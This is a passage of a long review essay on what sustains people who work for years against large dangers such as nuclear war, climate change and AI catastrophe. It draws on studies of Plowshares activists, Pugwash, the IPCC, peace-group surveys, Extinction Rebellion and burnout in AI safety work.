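A cause competes with a person's other commitments. If a schoolteacher with two children spends every Tuesday evening at a disarmament meeting, she has less time for supper and homework, and sooner or later she will probably stop going. If she instead teaches a unit on the arms race, takes the children to the August vigil and leaves the Tuesday meetings to a colleague without a family, she has much less to give up. Jonah House eased the same conflict with shared childcare, but its members had to live in a commune.

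All thirty activists had persisted, so the study can't show how many people tried the same methods and left anyway. It also isn't evidence for choosing ordinary life over close community, since the activists had both. People with jobs and families are limited in what they can risk, and a movement made up entirely of them would probably have very few members willing to cut through the fence of a missile silo.

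### Climate scientists who set their feelings aside

Climate scientists already work on the cause as their job, so their difficulty is keeping it from spoiling the rest of their lives rather than finding time for it. *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain* (Head and Harada, 2017) studies how Australian climate scientists do this. It uses the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's 1983 idea of emotional labour, the effort of managing one's feelings as part of a job. Climate scientists make this effort when they have to seem unmoved by their own results, as flight attendants do when they have to seem cheerful with a rude passenger.

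Head and Harada found several reasons for this. The norms of science favour detachment. Climate denial was influential in Australia, and an opponent could use any sign of distress to call scientists biased. The scientists also wanted to protect themselves and their families. They therefore emphasised dispassion, suppressed painful feelings, joked, and switched off from work when they could.

Head and Harada concluded that suppressing emotion enabled the scientists to persevere. This fits the wider review by Calabria and Marks. But Head and Harada also concluded that scientists need to acknowledge and discuss their anxiety, fear and loss.

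That recommendation doesn't follow from the finding that suppression helped them persevere, but it could still be right if suppression does harm elsewhere. A scientist who has trained herself not to imagine a city under water may be less able to explain the danger to the people who live there, and she may also be distant at home. Switching off is probably the safer habit, because leaving her laptop at the office on Friday lets her rest, while forcing down her dread after reading a frightening paper is more work.

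Other climate scientists reject the demand for dispassion altogether. In Islands Business' *‘We have emotions too’*, Lisa Schipper of the University of Bonn says that no science is neutral and that researchers should take steps to stop bias from taking over. Her colleague Maharaj asks where scientists would find the drive to do better if they didn't acknowledge their emotions. Neither argues against taking weekends off, and a scientist who admits in an interview that her results frighten her can still refuse to think about them on Sunday.

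### Rest during a permanent emergency

Resting is harder for someone who thinks that everyone may die within ten years. Luisa Rodriguez discussed this with Spencer Greenberg in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Greenberg runs a website about clearer thinking and has co-written a book on self-improvement. Before their conversation, Rodriguez had spoken to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks.

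The therapists said that newcomers often feel elated at first, because they believe they have learned something important that few others know. Some later develop a chronic, low-grade sense of emergency. They check the news compulsively and feel that they can't slow down. Over the years the stress can lead to burnout, often in a cycle where someone works as hard as possible, neglects her own needs, crashes and starts again.

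A standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy is to write down the evidence for and against a worry. A patient who worries that a friend dislikes her, because the friend hasn't replied to a message, usually finds that the evidence is thin and feels better. The exercise is unlikely to help someone who works on existential risk. Greenberg pointed out that such a person has often studied the evidence for years and concluded that the danger is real. If a therapist asks her to consider it again, she'll reach the same conclusion, and may decide that the therapist doesn't understand.

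The exercise may still be useful for smaller beliefs. Rodriguez admitted that a few extra hours in a week wouldn't decide how things went, and that her guilt came partly from feeling she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. A therapist can help a patient examine a belief like that without arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

Greenberg's main suggestion was to ask what fear is for. In her summary of the interview, Rodriguez (2026) describes fear as an alarm that prompts short bursts of drastic action. It helps someone run out of a burning house but is of little use to someone who must spend three years drafting safety standards. Greenberg borrowed a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns, in which people imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel and decide where to set it. Rodriguez found that she would turn it down a long way, though not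 to zero, even though she had been inclined to think that great fear was the correct response to great danger.

He also explained why following every piece of bad news doesn't get people used to it. A friend of his who is afraid of flying still flies regularly, but only after checking the weather again and again. The friend has never learned that flying is safe, only that it is safe if he checks. Someone who reads every post about AI may similarly come to feel that constant watching keeps her safe. As Rodriguez noted, the comparison is imperfect because flying really is safe. But reading about a new AI model doesn't make the model any safer. Greenberg recommends choosing a few reliable sources and ignoring the rest, so that people who need the news for their work can trust that they won't miss anything important.

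The case for rest is that it makes people more useful. Greenberg compared the work to training for the Olympics, where even an athlete who cared only about winning would take days off. He thought guilt could drive people to work hard but often did them serious psychological harm, and he suggested trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small tasks first. In a survey his team ran, the most common complaint was difficulty switching off, which 68% of respondents reported.

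Evidence from wartime factories is more relevant to policy analysts than evidence from athletes. The economist John Pencavel reanalysed records of British munitions workers in the First World War, most of them women, who were making shells that the army badly needed. Up to about 49 hours a week, their output rose in proportion to their hours. After that it rose more and more slowly, and they produced hardly more in 70 hours than in 56. Working on Sundays also reduced their weekly output. Desk work probably has a limit too, though it may be a different one.

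### Therapy groups and community health staff

Some organisations now offer help to people in this field. Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit, runs online groups mainly for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Much of the existential risk community comes from this movement. A trained volunteer, usually not a therapist, leads a small group through weekly exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and related methods. Unlike a climate café, the programme teaches techniques and expects participants to practise them between meetings and report back.

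Groups like these are much cheaper than individual therapy, and the other members don't need AI risk explained to them. Similar exercises, with light support from a non-specialist, have reduced mild and moderate depression and anxiety in many randomised trials. But most people in those trials had more common worries than human extinction.

The Centre for Effective Altruism also employs community health staff. They listen to people who are struggling or in conflict with others, suggest where to find help, and look into complaints of harassment and other misconduct. They aren't therapists, and they have advised organisers on whom to exclude from events, so some people may hesitate to tell them about a breakdown. An employer can avoid this problem by paying for an outside therapist who reports to nobody at work. But a therapist can't reduce anyone's workload, so a manager who wants people to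 rest has to do that too.

### How organisations turn alarm into routine

Meyer recounts that the atomic scientists who began campaigning in 1945 formed the Federation of American Scientists. Public concern faded within a few years, when people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. The scientists' organisations survived, partly because they gave their members regular things to do.

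The Pugwash conferences are a good example of a lasting organisation. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 people from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, and the conferences have continued ever since. Participants attend as individuals rather than as government representatives, and talk in private. A physicist frightened of the hydrogen bomb could spend the summer writing a paper on how to detect underground tests, and discuss it in September with a Soviet colleague who knew the subject. Historians give the meetings some credit for preparing the way for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, although Pugwash was one of many influences.

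The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the wartime bomb project in 1944, after learning that Germany wasn't building a bomb. He later ran Pugwash as secretary-general for its first sixteen years while he was professor of physics at a London hospital medical school, where he studied what radiation does to the body. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, when he was 86. He combined a normal career with work to prevent catastrophe for decades, but few people have his energy.

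The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has made its warning of catastrophe an annual event. In 1947 it put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands until he died in 1973. A board of experts has done so since, and now announces its decision each January. The hands were furthest from midnight in 1991, at seventeen minutes. In January 2026 the board set them at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet.

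The board sets the clock by judgement, without a formula. The clock didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended before the *Bulletin* could react. But it has worked well as a routine. Once a year the experts have to compare the present danger with last year's, and journalists know when to report on it. The clock has also remained in use after the deaths of its designer and the editor who first moved it.

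The IPCC has the most elaborate routine. Each assessment takes five to seven years. Governments agree on an outline, and the panel chooses authors nominated by governments and organisations. The authors write a first draft for other experts to review and a second for experts and governments. Finally, government delegates approve the summary line by line. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors had to answer more than 78,000 comments, several hundred each on average, so an author who despaired of the climate still had specific work to do.

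At the end of each cycle, the IPCC's authors have a finished report and can stop, even though the climate is still warming. More than half of the 721 experts first chosen for the sixth assessment had never worked on one before. The seventh cycle began in 2023 with another new set of authors, so the IPCC doesn't need anyone to stay hopeful for thirty years. But its authors keep their university posts and gain prestige from the work, and disarmament campaigners usually have neither advantage. The IPCC's survival is therefore weak evidence that a routine would be enough to sustain a poorer movement.

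### Survival between waves of protest

Movements that lose most of their supporters sometimes survive through a small core. Sociologists call this abeyance. Taylor and Crossley (2022), in *Abeyance*, define it as a holding pattern in which a movement keeps itself going in a hostile political climate, and so connects one period of mass protest to the next.

Verta Taylor developed the idea in 1989 from the history of the National Woman's Party, an American group that had fought for women's right to vote. It had 60,000 members in the last years of that campaign but 1,400 in 1952, about 200 of them active. These members kept working for equal rights while the press called feminists neurotic. When a mass women's movement returned in the 1960s, they helped get a ban on sex discrimination in employment into the Civil Rights Act, and some helped found the National Organization for Women. The party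 had also become rather exclusive. In 1947 some members accused the leader, Alice Paul, of treating her own circle as an elite, and the leadership resisted attempts to recruit more widely.

The disarmament movement has followed a similar pattern. Meyer writes in *Protest Cycles and Political Process* that small groups have protested against American nuclear policy since 1945, but the public has only occasionally joined them in large numbers. *From Activism to Apathy*, by Boyer, describes 1963 to the late 1970s as a time of public passivity. Most accounts date the next revival to NATO's decision in December 1979 to put new missiles in Europe, or to the Soviet-American confrontation of the early 1980s. Wittner (2003), in *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78*, argues that it began earlier, partly because the end of the Vietnam War freed experienced peace activists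 to work on disarmament. They were already organising when the public became alarmed.

The end of the Cold War was a harder test. In 1990 The Christian Science Monitor's *Finding the Next Frontier of Peace* reported that public support for American peace organisations had fallen steadily since the Washington summit of 1987. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) follows 411 groups that Colwell had surveyed in 1988. In 1992 the two researchers and their colleagues tried to contact them all again. They confirmed that 57 had closed or stopped working on peace. Another 33 had apparently vanished, since nobody answered the telephone and the post office returned their letters.

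Of the 411 groups, 90 (22%) had disbanded, but the survey had deliberately included a large share of the richer ones. Among the 272 groups with annual budgets of $30,000 or more, 39 (about 14%) had disbanded, compared with 51 (about 37%) of the 139 smaller groups. More than nine in ten peace groups were small, so probably about 35% of all peace groups disbanded, close to the usual estimate of a third.

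Money and organisation seem to have helped groups survive. Colwell and Bond report that Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo analysed the same data and found that small groups were more likely to close if they lacked a minimum of structure and resources. National groups did better if they worked on a broad range of peace issues and avoided public ties that damaged their reputation. These findings support the view that a cause needs lasting organisations, but money may have gone to the groups that already had the most committed members.

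Conviction mattered too. Four organisations, including the Fellowship of Reconciliation and the War Resisters League, formed the core of the American peace movement from the First World War to the 1990s, and three of the four were officially pacifist. Colwell and Bond note that few secular peace organisations without pacifist beliefs had lasted for many decades. A budget and a board of directors may keep an organisation open through a bad year, but to survive fifty years of public indifference it probably needs members who would oppose war whether or not the public cared.

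The core activists who stay in a shrinking movement can also make it harder for others to join. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* (Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith, 1996) compared the goals of peace groups in the 1988 and 1992 surveys. The groups had moved from specific demands, such as a freeze on nuclear weapons, to broader and more radical ones about global interdependence. The researchers thought this shift helped the groups keep their most committed activists but left them less able to reach a wider public, so it may have added to the movement's decline.

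### Whether routine breeds complacency

Someone who sleeps well, takes August off and pays into a pension may gradually stop acting as though the danger were real. Organisations can do the same. Colwell and Bond describe Suzanne Staggenborg's study of two women's groups in Chicago. One concentrated on becoming stable and well funded. It survived and won some policy changes, but its goals narrowed and it became less able to try new tactics. The other stayed informal and invented new tactics, some of which added to the first group's agenda, but informal groups are less likely to last.

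Non-profit organisations are also bad at noticing that they have failed. Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who had earlier studied the communes, found with David Summers that most non-profits don't try to measure their effectiveness, because their results are intangible. When they miss a goal, they tend to conclude that they should try harder. A conference can continue for decades without achieving its purpose because people are used to attending it.

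Some climate scientists think this has happened to them. In 2021 Bruce Glavovic, an IPCC author, and two colleagues wrote that governments had broken their side of a bargain by ignoring the science. They called for a halt to IPCC assessments, arguing that another report would only document the failure in more detail. Routine can also keep people in work that makes the danger worse. When Rotblat left the bomb project, most of his colleagues stayed, although many had joined for the same reason.

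Defenders of routine reply that calm people aren't necessarily complacent. Ambulance crews work in shifts, follow procedures and take lunch breaks, and nobody thinks this means they take emergencies less seriously. Stopping the IPCC's assessments would put pressure on governments only if governments missed the assessments, and it would break up teams that could take years to rebuild. Paid staff don't always weaken a movement's volunteers either. Kleidman (1994) compared three American peace campaigns between 1936 and 1986 and found that professionals and volunteers worked together in several ways.

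Unlike an ambulance service, which can track how many of its patients live, Pugwash and the IPCC can't count the catastrophes they prevent. They need someone who checks every few years whether the routine still does any good and has the authority to end it if it doesn't.

The case for routine also depends on having plenty of time. A group that waited out the 1970s could help lead the protests of the 1980s, but a researcher who expects superhuman AI within three years may see little point in building an organisation to last until 2060. She might reasonably work longer hours than a climate scientist and give up more of her private life for a while. But the munitions workers were in a hurry too, and their extra hours eventually produced almost no extra shells.

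## Does persistence depend on expecting to succeed?

Most protesters are volunteers, so they have no salary to keep them working through a year when they stop believing they can win. Many should quit in such a year if hope keeps them going, but continue much as before if duty does. The closest thing to a test came when activists brought the Plowshares movement from the United States to Europe. The Americans hammer on weapons to bear witness, while many of those who did so in Sweden and Britain also wanted to win.

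Nepstad and Vinthagen wrote the fullest account of what followed. Stellan Vinthagen co-founded the Swedish movement and was a Plowshares activist for nearly 15 years. He had minutes, newsletters and field notes that an outsider would have lacked, but he was not a neutral observer, because he was explaining the failure of a movement he had helped to build.

### Sweden chooses results

Per Herngren, a Swede on an exchange with a peace organisation in Syracuse, New York, went to rallies for the activists on trial for damaging B-52 bombers in 1983. The following year he and seven others wrecked parts of a missile launcher at a factory in Florida. Swedish news agencies covered his trial closely, so he was fairly well known by the time the United States deported him. At home he and others began planning a Swedish movement. Sweden had no nuclear weapons but was one of the world's ten largest arms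 exporters, so they targeted the arms trade.

The Swedes soon dropped most of the Christian symbolism. One group tried pouring pig's blood, but the smell made the guard dogs aggressive. The Swedes also openly told the police and the manufacturers that an action was coming, but not when. When one activist's father threatened to call the police, the activist told him to go ahead, since the group had already contacted them.

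In 1989 the organisers founded a community called Omega, modelled on Jonah House, and in the early 1990s some 50 to 60 people moved to the area to live in or near it. They held retreats like the American ones but changed the name from "Faith and Resistance" to "Hope and Resistance" and added workshops on juggling and salsa dancing.

Hasse Leander, a Swedish activist who compared the American and Swedish movements in 1997, wrote that the Americans didn't worry about being effective, whereas most Swedish activists valued their actions because they thought them effective. He thought most of the Swedes would consider doing something else if they noticed that nothing was changing, as we would expect of people who depend on hope.

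After long discussion, many of the Swedes chose political influence over bearing witness. They needed many people for that, so they held disarmament camps and invited everyone from anarchists to liberals and Christians. About 200 people came in the summer of 1992, some for only a day or two, and few of them broke the law. In 1993 the organisers required a stay of at least a week, and 60 came. In 1995 they expected everybody to stay for all three weeks and take direct action, and 25 came.

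These figures may reflect how few people can spare three weeks, rather than discouragement within the movement. Half of the 1993 campers, about 30 people, took part in disarmament actions, so the number willing to risk arrest may hardly have changed by 1995.

Meanwhile, Omega was falling apart over personal conflicts and disagreements about its purpose. In 1995 many of the activists set up an ordinary membership organisation, Svärd till Plogbillar ("Swords into Ploughshares"), with a newsletter and annual meetings. People could now belong without living in a commune or risking jail, and membership reached 150 to 200.

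The members quarrelled almost from the start. From 1997 some of them held talks with Bofors, a company that sold arms to the Indonesian military, which was abusing human rights in East Timor. Others thought the talks amounted to being bought off. They had agreed to decide everything by consensus, but newer members complained that a few strong personalities got their way. They also fought over how much time to spend on the group's own dynamics. Some resigned, others moved to different causes, and in 2000 those who remained suspended the organisation. The Swedes who had preferred witness didn't continue for much longer, since the study reported no known further Plowshares action in Sweden by 2008.

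### Britain splits

Stephen Hancock, an Oxford student, visited Jonah House and came home to recruit. The actions that followed were in the American style, and the activists cared little about the verdict. In March 1990 Hancock and a Quaker, Mike Hutchinson, smashed the cockpit of an American F-111 at the Upper Heyford air base and poured blood on the controls for its nuclear weapons. Each received 15 months in prison. About three years later Chris Cole did similar damage at a British Aerospace factory and received eight months.

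The next group wanted to be acquitted. In 1996 three women broke into a British Aerospace site and hammered on an attack aircraft bound for Indonesia. They left a video at the scene showing how they had already tried to stop the sale by legal means. The police seized it as evidence, so the jury saw it. The women and Angie Zelter, a supporter charged with conspiracy, argued that they had acted to prevent a greater crime. The jury found all four not guilty, the movement's first full acquittal.

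That same year the International Court of Justice advised that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. Zelter concluded that a mass campaign might force the government to comply, and designed one that required much less of participants. Members of Trident Ploughshares mostly block roads and trespass at Faslane, the Scottish base of Britain's nuclear submarines. Most of those arrested soon go free, typically with a £50 fine. Several hundred people gathered at Faslane in August 1998, and police arrested more than 100.

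By 2008 the group claimed 2,240 arrests and 530 trials, some ending in acquittal. In 2007 a nearly continuous year-long blockade of Faslane led to another 1,150 arrests, and the Scottish Parliament voted 71 to 16 against replacing the submarines. Nepstad and Vinthagen say only that the campaign may have contributed to such opposition. The decision belonged to the British government, which went ahead with new submarines.

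Other British activists kept to the American model and called themselves "orthodox". In 2000 Susan van der Hijden and the priest Martin Newell attacked trucks used to carry nuclear weapons. They had first planned to act with people from Trident Ploughshares, but one of them feared Newell wasn't ready for prison. Van der Hijden recalled that she and Newell were thinking of five or ten years inside, while the others thought three months was a lot. Newell refused bail because he believed accepting it would weaken their witness. The orthodox group managed four actions in a decade. Its members judged themselves by whether they had been faithful, so they might not call that failure.

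### Why the comparison doesn't settle the matter

These four cases can't show how much a group's attitude to results affects whether its work lasts. The American and Swedish cases suggest that work done as witness lasts longer than work done for results, but the two British groups suggest the opposite, and the four differ in many other ways.

| Group | Members | Organisation | Usual punishment | Record by 2008 |
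|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two-thirds Catholic, nearly all believers | Communities around the Berrigan brothers | One to two years in prison | About 50 actions since 1980 |
| Sweden | Religious and secular | A commune, then an egalitarian membership body | Lighter than in the United States | Ended in 2000 |
| Trident Ploughshares | Religious and secular | Small groups under rules fixed in advance | A £50 fine | Active for a decade |
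| British orthodox group | Strongly Christian | A few fragile communities | Often months in prison | Four actions in a decade |

Nepstad and Vinthagen emphasise organisation most. Zelter and six others wrote the rules of Trident Ploughshares before they recruited anyone, and declared them closed to debate. Members worked in groups of three to fifteen and sent representatives to a meeting twice a year, so they had few chances to fall out. The Swedes recruited first and then argued about everything, because they wanted their organisation to be a model of the society they hoped for. This explanation is plausible, but the Swedish quarrels were partly between veterans and young recruits who accused them of dominating. Vinthagen was presumably one of those veterans, and another member might have told the story differently.

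Wanting results is also different from expecting them. Nobody asked the Swedes each year how likely they thought they were to end the arms trade, and a member who left because she couldn't bear the meetings may have been as hopeful as ever. Zelter's group had chosen aims it could hardly fail to meet. Its organisers wrote that if the police stopped them before they reached the fence "we will not have failed", because they also meant to change the public's mind.

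A group's survival also doesn't show that its members persisted. Trident Ploughshares could have filled its blockades with new people every year, whereas the American movement depended on a few people who kept going back to prison. One Swedish activist said that those who had served a prison term were more likely to drop out, because they felt they had done their part. That is only one person's impression, but it points to a weakness in duty as a motive for decades of work, since people can come to feel they have fulfilled it.

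The American movement is better evidence that people persist out of duty. Nepstad (2008) observes in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of her book on the movement, that it persisted steadily through the arms race, the end of the Cold War and the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001. If its members had relied on hope of success, their activity should have risen and fallen with their prospects. But they also had communal homes, friends and faith throughout those years, and any of these could have kept their activity steady.

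### What gets people to join

Psychologists have measured hope, fear and anger in large groups of people, but they have mostly studied why people start taking action. *Grief, anger, hope* (Frost, 2023) describes a Norwegian study that asked 2,000 people about their feelings on the climate and suggested that anger might motivate activism more than hope does. Cologna, Hoogendoorn and Brick surveyed 638 university students in Switzerland for *To strike or not to strike?* and linked taking part in school climate strikes to enjoying protest, thinking it effective and believing that the strikes had succeeded.

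The largest experiment tested 17 ways of engaging 31,324 American adults with climate change. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* reports that advocacy rose most when people felt negative and positive emotions together, such as anger or guilt with hope or pride. The disarmament speakers Benford studied struggled to produce this mixture.

These findings may not apply to someone in her tenth year of activism, who already knows the danger, has heard the arguments, and would lose friends by leaving. *A Unique Motivational Profile for Activists?* compared activists with sympathisers and found that social ties within the movement and a feeling of empowerment helped to predict activists' engagement, beyond the usual motives. Even the decision to join isn't always based on the chance of success. *Scientists as activists*, based on two years of fieldwork with Scientists for Extinction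 Rebellion in Britain, found that acting alongside other scientists, sometimes in lab coats, made a first protest feel legitimate and gave people a sense of belonging.

### What keeps them there

Researchers who want to know why people stay should also talk to those who left, but few do. For *Remaining in or leaving climate activism*, Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 current and 13 former members of Extinction Rebellion in Sweden. The former members had been active for 1.4 years on average, and the current members for 2.5.

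Protesters who left and protesters who stayed both doubted that their protests were working. Those who left had often joined to set off a mass mobilisation, and they lost their reason to take part when the crowds stopped growing. Having friends in the movement did not keep them from leaving. Those who stayed had either settled for smaller effects, such as alerting a few more people, or expected a long struggle that would eventually turn in their favour. Some said their doubts mattered less as their sense of obligation grew.

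This looks like good evidence that people can persist without expecting to win soon, but weaker evidence that a patient attitude *causes* persistence. The interviewees were explaining their choices afterwards, and someone who wants to keep her friends and her identity as an activist has a motive to find her group's small effects impressive. Several who left also gave other reasons, including burnout and a flat organisation in which a few people quietly took charge and nobody could settle a quarrel. The Swedish Plowshares activists had similar problems with their organisation.

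In *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026) analysed survey replies from 1,375 people on Extinction Rebellion UK's mailing list. They distinguished three beliefs that people often group together as efficacy: that the movement can achieve its political aims, that protest makes the movement stronger, and that one's own participation contributes something.

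Believing in political success made no detectable difference to what people intended to do next. Its standardised coefficient, which measures how far intentions shift when a belief rises by one standard deviation, was 0.05 for lawful protest and 0.03 for protest that breaks the rules. The other two beliefs did predict both kinds of protest, though weakly, with coefficients between 0.07 and 0.11. Anger at the treatment of protesters also predicted both, and its coefficient reached 0.17 for lawful protest. Fear made people less willing to break the rules. Past experience of surveillance, arrest, fines or jail was the best predictor of willingness to break them, with a coefficient of 0.30.

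Fewer than 1% of the people invited gave usable answers, and half of those who did were 63 or older. The survey missed anyone who had despaired and unsubscribed. It also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether arrest hardens people or whether people who are already hardened are more likely to be arrested. Still, if people needed hope of victory to persist, these members should have shown it, since they had seen few victories. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Movement Survey 2026* (2026) found a similar attitude among 705 respondents. Almost two-thirds felt morally obliged to join protests, though they rated the group only somewhat effective in achieving its climate goals. They were more confident that it strengthened solidarity among activists.

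Studies that follow the same people over time can give better evidence of cause and effect. *When the Smoke Will Not Clear* (2025) surveyed 871 people in February, May and August 2020, after the bushfires of Australia's "black summer". It measured political despair, which *No Matter What We Do, Nothing Is Enough* (2025) describes as an emotion centred on injustice that the political system seems unable to change. The analysis separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person. It found little evidence that people became less willing to act after their despair rose. Instead, people tended to feel more despair after taking action, perhaps because lobbying a government showed them how little it intended to do.

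If this is right, a movement's most active members may be gloomy because of their work and still carry on. But six months is a short time, the study measured what people intended to do, and the pandemic disrupted plans for protest when it began between the first and second rounds.

In other panel studies, hope matters more. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Cohen-Eick, Shuman and colleagues followed Israel's year-long protest for the resignation of Benjamin Netanyahu. According to the summary by Eklöf and colleagues, people were more likely to keep protesting if they thought the change they wanted was close and if they weren't exhausted. *Becoming a climate activist* interviewed 23 newcomers to climate groups and surveyed them again five months later. Those who felt effective and positive were more likely to still be engaged.

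*What Sustains Youth Activism?* surveyed 193 young climate activists in India three times over six weeks. In any one round, those who saw tangible achievements were more likely to have kept up or increased their activity. But few of the results held from one round to the next. The most consistent finding was that school and family duties interfered with their activism.

The studies may disagree partly because the participants faced different tasks. A prime minister can resign at any time, so a protester in Jerusalem can reasonably ask whether victory is near. Stopping climate change will take far longer, and people who need a quick victory have probably left the movement by their third year. Newcomers, who have few friends in the movement and no long habit of protest, seem to need some sign of progress. The evidence suggests that veterans are sustained by a modest hope, the belief that their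 effort adds something, combined with anger or a sense of duty. There is little evidence that they must expect to win.

### How people respond to defeat

A clear defeat should show how much persistence depends on hope, because it lowers everyone's expectations at once. Tausch and Becker (2013), in *Emotional reactions to success and failure of collective action*, surveyed 98 people before and after German student protests against tuition fees brought both a success and a failure. Anger about the failure predicted willingness to protest again. Pride in the success also predicted it, but indirectly, by making people think that protest works. So bad news can also keep people going if they blame somebody for it.

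For some people, persistence does not depend on expecting to succeed. *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement* used surveys from before and after Australia's 2017 debate on same-sex marriage. The 420 supporters, who won, became more united. The 419 opponents divided, with some resigned to the result, others partly withdrawing, and others more committed than before. Averaging across all the opponents would have hidden these differences, and studying only those who were still campaigning would have suggested that defeat increases commitment.

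Some committed people respond to failure by changing what they count as success. In *If it matters for the group then it matters to me*, Blackwood and Louis (2012) followed experienced activists who had protested against the Iraq war and failed to get the troops withdrawn. Those who identified most strongly as activists came to see influencing government decisions as less important. This may be wise if the protests also trained people for later campaigns, but it can also let a group repeat a failed tactic for years. Others keep their goal but question the democratic rules for pursuing it. Winnifred Louis told PsyPost (*New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters*) that in simulations, protesters' support for democracy was high but began to erode when the authorities consistently ignored conventional action.

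### A study that could decide the question

Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2022) complained in *Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action* that psychologists had rarely produced causal evidence about what draws people into climate activism. There is even less evidence about what makes them stay. To find out, researchers would need to follow people from when they join a movement, as *Becoming a climate activist* recommends, and keep following those who leave. A good study might follow two thousand newcomers for five years and record which meetings and protests they actually attend. Every few months, researchers would ask them how likely they think victory is, what difference they think their work makes if they don't win, how strongly they feel obliged to act, how many friends they have in the group and how tired they are.

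Members who lose hope of victory but keep their sense of duty would be the most informative. If they leave as often as people who have lost both, duty isn't enough to keep people involved, but if they stay as long as people who have kept both, hope of victory isn't necessary.

Even then, a member might lose hope *because* she was already exhausted and on her way out. Studying changes in hope caused by events outside the group would help. In Germany, for example, a 2021 court ruling forced the government to tighten its climate law, and the government weakened it again in 2023, according to In-Mind. A panel study already running in 2021 could have compared what the same members did after each change.

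Researchers could also run a trial, randomly assigning local groups to receive a monthly report of real progress, an equally long piece on why the work is right, or neither, and comparing attendance two years later. Both texts could be truthful, so researchers wouldn't have to deceive volunteers about their chances. They would have to record leaving a group separately from leaving the cause, since three of the 13 people who had left Extinction Rebellion in Sweden were still working on the climate through party politics or journalism. Because members of a group influence one another, the trial would need dozens of groups, which a large climate movement could supply but the existential risk community might not have.

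## Does the belief or the job cause the distress?

Burnout was one of the reasons people gave for leaving Extinction Rebellion in Sweden. They had spent more than a year thinking about climate disaster, but they had also given their free time to a group in which nobody could settle disputes. The working conditions alone might explain the burnout, since staff in badly run hospitals burn out without expecting a catastrophe.

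People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from causing a catastrophe, disagree about what causes distress in the field. Some think contemplating catastrophe is a special burden, while others think long hours, insecure jobs and competition for status explain most of the distress. The answer affects what employers should spend money on. A therapist who understands AI risk may help someone who can't sleep for fear of extinction, but can't do much for someone whose contract is about to end.

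### Two explanations

A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety argues in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that they have distinctive problems besides pessimism, because the field "is not an ordinary field to work in". *Knowing too much alone* suggests that some of them are distressed about an anticipated future, and that this distress grows as the evidence accumulates.

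That idea comes from research on soldiers. In a 2015 study, the psychologists Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin asked Danish soldiers who were about to leave for Afghanistan whether they had intrusive images of terrible things that might happen there. Those who had more of these images tended to have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress later. *Knowing too much alone* identifies no similar study of people in AI safety and acknowledges that it reasons mostly by analogy. The analogy is rather loose, because soldiers know when their deployment will end.

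Those who blame the job can draw on standard research about burnout. Christina Maslach and Michael Leiter trace burnout to mismatches between people and their work, such as too many tasks, too little control, unfair treatment or bad relations with colleagues. These problems can also occur in jobs that have nothing to do with catastrophe, such as office work at an insurance company.

Zsolt Kelly Bene, who does not work in AI safety, argued for this explanation in a 2026 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bene accepted that the special burden probably plays a part but called that idea flattering, since people may like to think they are suffering because their work is exceptionally important. Bene argued that AI safety may simply have "reproduced a familiar high-pressure knowledge-work environment".

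The two explanations are hard to separate because the belief changes how people do the job. An accountant can go home at six because the work can wait until morning, but a researcher who thinks she might help prevent extinction has a reason to stay until nine every night. If she burns out after two years of this, it is because of the long hours, which she worked because of her belief.

### Surveys of people who work on catastrophe

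Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare or building the effective altruism community. He described the results in his interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

The median respondent chose six psychological difficulties from a list. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by impostor syndrome, which is the fear of not being good enough for one's position (60%), some experience of burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer people reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%). About half (52%) said their difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have a clinical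 disorder such as major depression.

This ranking gives some support to the view that the job causes the distress. If dread of extinction were the main problem, we might expect fear of death to be more common than impostor syndrome, which occurs in any competitive profession. But guilt and trouble switching off could easily come from the belief. One respondent wrote that because the need in the world is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

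Greenberg thought that status mattered too. People may compete to work the hardest because they expect their community to admire it, even when they already work harder than anyone admires. Rodriguez said that she had always told herself she worked hard purely to do good, but that she also wanted her manager to think well of her.

The survey is a poor test of whether expecting catastrophe is harmful because it mixes people who do different kinds of work. Someone who works on factory farming is distressed by suffering happening now, and a community builder may spend most of her day organising conferences. Separate results for each group would help, but with perhaps thirty people in a group, only a very large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

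Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*, surveyed 249 scholars in Chile who study climate change. They first asked how often the scholars felt distress about its expected effects, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("every day"). The average was 3.36, and 47% felt it frequently or every day.

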